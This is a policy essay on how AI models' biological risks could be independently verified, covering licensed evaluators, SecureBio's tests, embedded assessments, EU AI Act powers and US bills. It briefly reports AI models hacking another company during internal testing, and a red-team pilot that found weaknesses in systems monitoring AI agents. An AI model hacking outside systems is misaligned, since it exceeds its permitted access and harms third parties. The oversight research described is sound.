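Several American lawmakers want to turn private evaluation into a licensed profession. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organisations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) examine how to do this through independent verification organisations, which would be licensed bodies of experts that assess whether an AI system meets set criteria. The paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI and could gain from such a system, but much of the paper warns about it.

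The main worry about private evaluators is that AI developers choose and pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to grade their securities, and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them the top grade. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and many risky securities got top grades. An AI developer could likewise look for the evaluator most likely to approve its model.

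To keep companies from choosing and paying their evaluators directly, Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund that companies would have to pay fees into. A separate administrator would use it to hire the evaluators. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors of public companies in the US, is already funded by compulsory fees. Kalkar and colleagues would also ban evaluators from selling advice on how to fix the problems they find. US law similarly bans financial auditors from selling some services to the companies they audit.

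Several of their other proposals would help with biological testing. The evaluator would write down its methods and the evidence it needs before testing, and an outside authority would settle disputes over access. The evaluator could conclude that the evidence was insufficient, so a company would gain little from withholding a version of its model without safeguards. Each evaluation would produce a public statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limits, but only the company and the overseeing body would get the full report.

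Funding cannot quickly create more evaluators, however. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified people, many of whom have close ties to staff at the frontier companies and similar ideas about which AI risks matter. They also want evaluators to focus less exclusively on catastrophes and work more on everyday harms, such as unfair hiring software. If lawmakers follow that advice without paying to train more evaluators, biological testing will compete for the same people with testing of AI used in hiring and schools.

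Biology has so few evaluators that one organisation, SecureBio, is involved in much of the testing. The EU's AI Office chose a group that includes SecureBio to develop biological tests, and SecureBio (2026) described the contract as its second major government award, after one from CAISI. Part of the work is to fit SecureBio's existing virology test into the European Commission's system. Anthropic and OpenAI already report scores on that test, and UK AISI wrote ReproBAIT with SecureBio.

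If the virology test has a blind spot, a developer, a private evaluator and a regulator could therefore all report the same reassuring score.

SecureBio keeps some tasks private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on the tasks it shares. If a model scored 61% on the shared tasks and 45% on equally hard private ones, to use invented figures, the gap would suggest that it had trained on material similar to the shared tasks. The comparison catches leaks, but not an error that SecureBio's specialists made in both sets.

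### Would evaluators inside the companies help with biology?

Most outside evaluators test a model through an online connection that the developer controls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by the research organisation GovAI, proposes placing evaluators inside the company instead, with access to systems, staff and documents similar to what employees assessing the same risks have.

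METR ran the first pilot in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's models had hacked another company during internal testing. The investigators could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they had to use unreliable AI agents for much of the analysis. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host evaluators of this kind.

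Charnock and colleagues want the assessments to be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not criticism, and serious unresolved concerns would go to its board or a similar body. Kalkar and colleagues report that disputes over publishing have already arisen under the companies' new arrangements, so these terms matter as much as access to the companies' offices.

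The proposal covers how a company monitors its internal AI agents, how it restricts them, and whether its models behave as intended. It understandably leaves out biology. To measure how much virology a model knows, a team needs virologists, good questions and a version of the model without safeguards. The team can work with all of these remotely, so being based at the company would add little.

Biological safeguards depend partly on what happens inside the company. An outside tester can measure how often a filter blocks a request, but not how quickly staff review a warning, whether they ban the user, or which customers have looser filters. For example, The Next Web reported in August that 133 million contractor chats ran with the bioweapon filters off, which an evaluator testing the public product would probably not have discovered.

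An embedded biologist could also check a verdict such as the one on Mythos 5.1. The evidence for it included long expert sessions, and the biologist could read the full transcripts, look for sessions the system card left out and ask the participants whether the summary was fair. The dangerous material would stay in the building, which should make a company more willing to show it. The work might take a few weeks for each major model, and the biologist would not need to be there permanently.

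### What can the European Union require?

SecureBio's reports and the embedded pilots both depend on an invitation. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes early access to Claude Mythos Preview as "an ad hoc success" that worked only because one company chose to act responsibly.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators legal powers instead of relying on goodwill. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can use this power when a company's documents do not show whether the company has complied, or to investigate a serious risk, especially after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code. Refusing access can lead to a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also require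 a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

These powers are stronger than any voluntary agreement on who picks the version to be tested and what happens if it fails. They are weaker on timing and publication. A model does not need the Commission's approval before release, so an evaluation would probably come afterwards, and Article 92 does not require the result to be published. Under the Act's original timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, so they are about four months old. Its biological tests are also recent, since SecureBio announced its three-year contract in February.

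Companies mostly assess themselves until the Commission intervenes. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how they can meet their duties under the Act. According to Charnock and colleagues, it requires signatories to include qualified independent external evaluators in testing. The Code allows exceptions, for example when a company searches early enough but cannot find a qualified evaluator. That exception could apply in biology, where there are few qualified evaluators.

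The Act also leaves companies considerable freedom over how they assess biological risk, according to GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, published in October 2026. It identifies three weaknesses:

- Companies use different methods, human comparisons and report formats, so the AI Office cannot easily compare their results.
- Most tests concern the ordinary public version, and the versions for trusted customers get less consistent attention.
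- The AI Office sees little of how companies monitor and respond to biological findings before and after release.

The second weakness applies directly to Mythos, which only vetted organisations can use.

GovAI made nine recommendations and prioritized five, under which companies would test the biological risks of trusted access, set up monitoring and incident reporting after release, report how well their safeguards withstand misuse, tie each capability threshold to a named response, and report uplift in a standard format. Some of these would need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

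A standard reporting format would solve some basic problems. For example, UK AISI's published results on novices who planned a virology procedure left out both groups' success rates. Requiring both rates, the group sizes and the model version would let readers see how large the effect was. If the response to crossing a threshold were also set in advance, a company that crossed it could not decide afterward what that meant.

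GovAI is in the same group of contractors as SecureBio, so it may gain work if the Commission asks for more biological testing. But its three criticisms do not depend on that interest. Anyone can compare two companies' system cards and see that their tests differ.

### American states and Congress

In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense noted in *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* that no federal framework requires developers to evaluate biological risk before releasing a model. States have acted before the federal government. The table is based on Kalkar and colleagues' survey of legislation, which runs to October 2026.

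| Measure | Status | Compulsory for developers? | What it would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Yes, for large frontier developers from 2028 | Yearly audit by a competent, financially independent outsider |
| California SB 813 | Law since September 2026 | No | Lets organisations earn official status as verifiers |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Law since May 2026 | No | Pilot with up to five verifiers, whose approval can help a company in court |
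| Virginia HB 797 | Law since April 2026 | No | Orders a study of whether verifiers would be useful |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | No | Would license verifiers |
| Great American AI Act | Federal discussion draft, June 2026 | Not settled, as it is only a draft | CAISI would license verifiers, who would audit frontier models twice a year |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Yes, for the largest developers | Assessment every six months by verifiers that the Commerce Department licenses |

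Only Illinois has made outside checks compulsory, and its law may lead to less biological testing than it seems to. It requires each large developer to publish its approach to catastrophic risk and to hire an outsider every year to audit its compliance with the law. An auditor could do this by checking that the company ran the biological tests it described, without querying the model. Accountants would consider this closer to an attestation engagement than a direct one. The audit could still catch a company that skipped a promised test or misreported its score.

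Timing is also a problem for all the compulsory proposals. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 ten weeks apart. An audit every six months could miss both launches, and a yearly one could cover several models that customers no longer use. The public would therefore learn more from these audits about a company's habits than about a particular model.

The federal proposals also depend on the Commerce Department. If CAISI became the licensing body, every private evaluator's verdict would rely partly on a centre with little protection from political control. The discussion draft would override some state AI laws, so its effect on Illinois's audits would depend on the final wording.

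Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill in Congress, according to Kalkar and colleagues. It would let the government act only if an evaluation found that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", such as a biological weapon that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Biology tests could rarely justify that finding, because they can show that a model would help an attacker but not that anyone is planning an attack.

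Britain seems to have no comparable bill, so a British minister who wanted a compulsory test would have to start with new legislation.

### The seven answers side by side

The table compares current government testing with SecureBio's terms, the embedded assessments that Charnock and colleagues propose, and the EU's powers.

| Question | Government institutes | SecureBio | Embedded evaluators | European Commission |
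|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Taxpayers | Sometimes the developer, sometimes SecureBio | Left to each agreement | Taxpayers |
| Who picks the version? | The developer, by agreement | The developer, at SecureBio's request | The evaluator, with access like an employee's | The Commission |
| Who sets the timing? | Mostly the developer | Mostly the developer | Continuous access | The Commission, probably after release |
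| Who writes the tests? | Officials, specialists and public sources | SecureBio | The evaluator | Contractors, including SecureBio |
| What counts as a pass? | Nothing published | No pass mark | No biological standard yet | Mostly the developer's own criteria, which the Commission can question |
| Who sees the result? | Mostly officials and the developer | The public, apart from sensitive details | The public, at least quarterly | The Commission, with no duty to publish |
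| What follows from a fail? | Private talks and fixes | Fixes and public criticism | A warning to the board | Fines, restrictions or a recall |

SecureBio does best on publication, and the Commission does best on consequences. None of the bodies in the table has its own public pass mark for biological tests. The table does not show the government institutes' clearest advantage, their secret knowledge of weapons, because it affects the quality of their questions.

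### What would compulsion cost?

The usual objection to compulsory testing is that too few people can do it. Suppose, as an illustration, that six developers each release four major models a year, and that testing each model takes four biologists three weeks. That is 288 person-weeks a year, enough for six or seven full-time specialists. Even a poorly funded centre could hire that many if it could find them outside the companies, though launches in the same month would still cause delays.

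Uplift trials are much harder to scale. Running a trial the size of the 2025 study for each of the 24 models would require 3,672 volunteers. A law could reasonably require exams, agent tasks and expert sessions for every major model, but it would have to reserve trials for perhaps one or two models a year.

Legally required testing might also narrow testers' access. When SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI suggested ways to draw out the model's full ability, while SecureBio kept control of its methods. A company facing a fine might hand over only what the law requires and have its lawyers answer testers' questions. The option to report "insufficient evidence" would reduce this risk, because a company that did the minimum could face a public statement that its model could not be assessed.

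Box-ticking is probably the most serious drawback in biology. Kalkar and colleagues warn that a profitable evaluation industry may reduce its work to quick checklists. A law that named particular tests would make this worse. A list written in 2024 would by now force companies to spend money on tests that are too easy for the best models. GovAI's approach suits a fast-moving subject better because it standardises how companies report uplift and leaves the choice of test open.

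### Mixed designs

A government could supply the authority and the secret knowledge while another body did the testing. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes this arrangement for the hacking benchmark under Executive Order 14409. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as assessors. These are private or university-run bodies that work almost entirely for the government. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

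The centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not need developers' money. Liu accepts that an extra assessor would take time and resources but thinks this is manageable. The centres she suggests have experience in AI and computer security. A biological version of her proposal would need a centre with cleared biologists, and preferably a laboratory.

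This design would improve secret tests more than it would inform the public. The assessors would depend on federal contracts, which could make them reluctant to contradict an administration that wanted good news about American companies. Their reports would also stay classified unless the government chose to release something.

A paper on AI and biosecurity from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that the government license private firms as technical auditors to enforce biological safeguards in frontier models. The government would define the safety outcomes, NIST or CAISI would write the technical standards, and treaties could later extend the system abroad.

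*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from another Harvard project, treats general-purpose AI models as one part of preventing biological attacks, alongside controls on biological data, specialised AI tools and DNA orders. Most of its chapters cover detecting an outbreak, tracing its source, responding and recovering, all of which would still help if an evaluator wrongly passed a model.

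Licensed auditing depends on an outcome that different auditors can measure in the same way. A rule that "the model must not meaningfully help a beginner" would leave each firm to decide what "meaningfully" means, and two firms could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. Safeguards are easier to measure consistently. A rule could require that a skilled team fail to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse within 40 hours, with the team's access and budget fixed in advance. The 40-hour limit is only an illustration, but UK AISI has already timed its own attacks on safeguards in this way.
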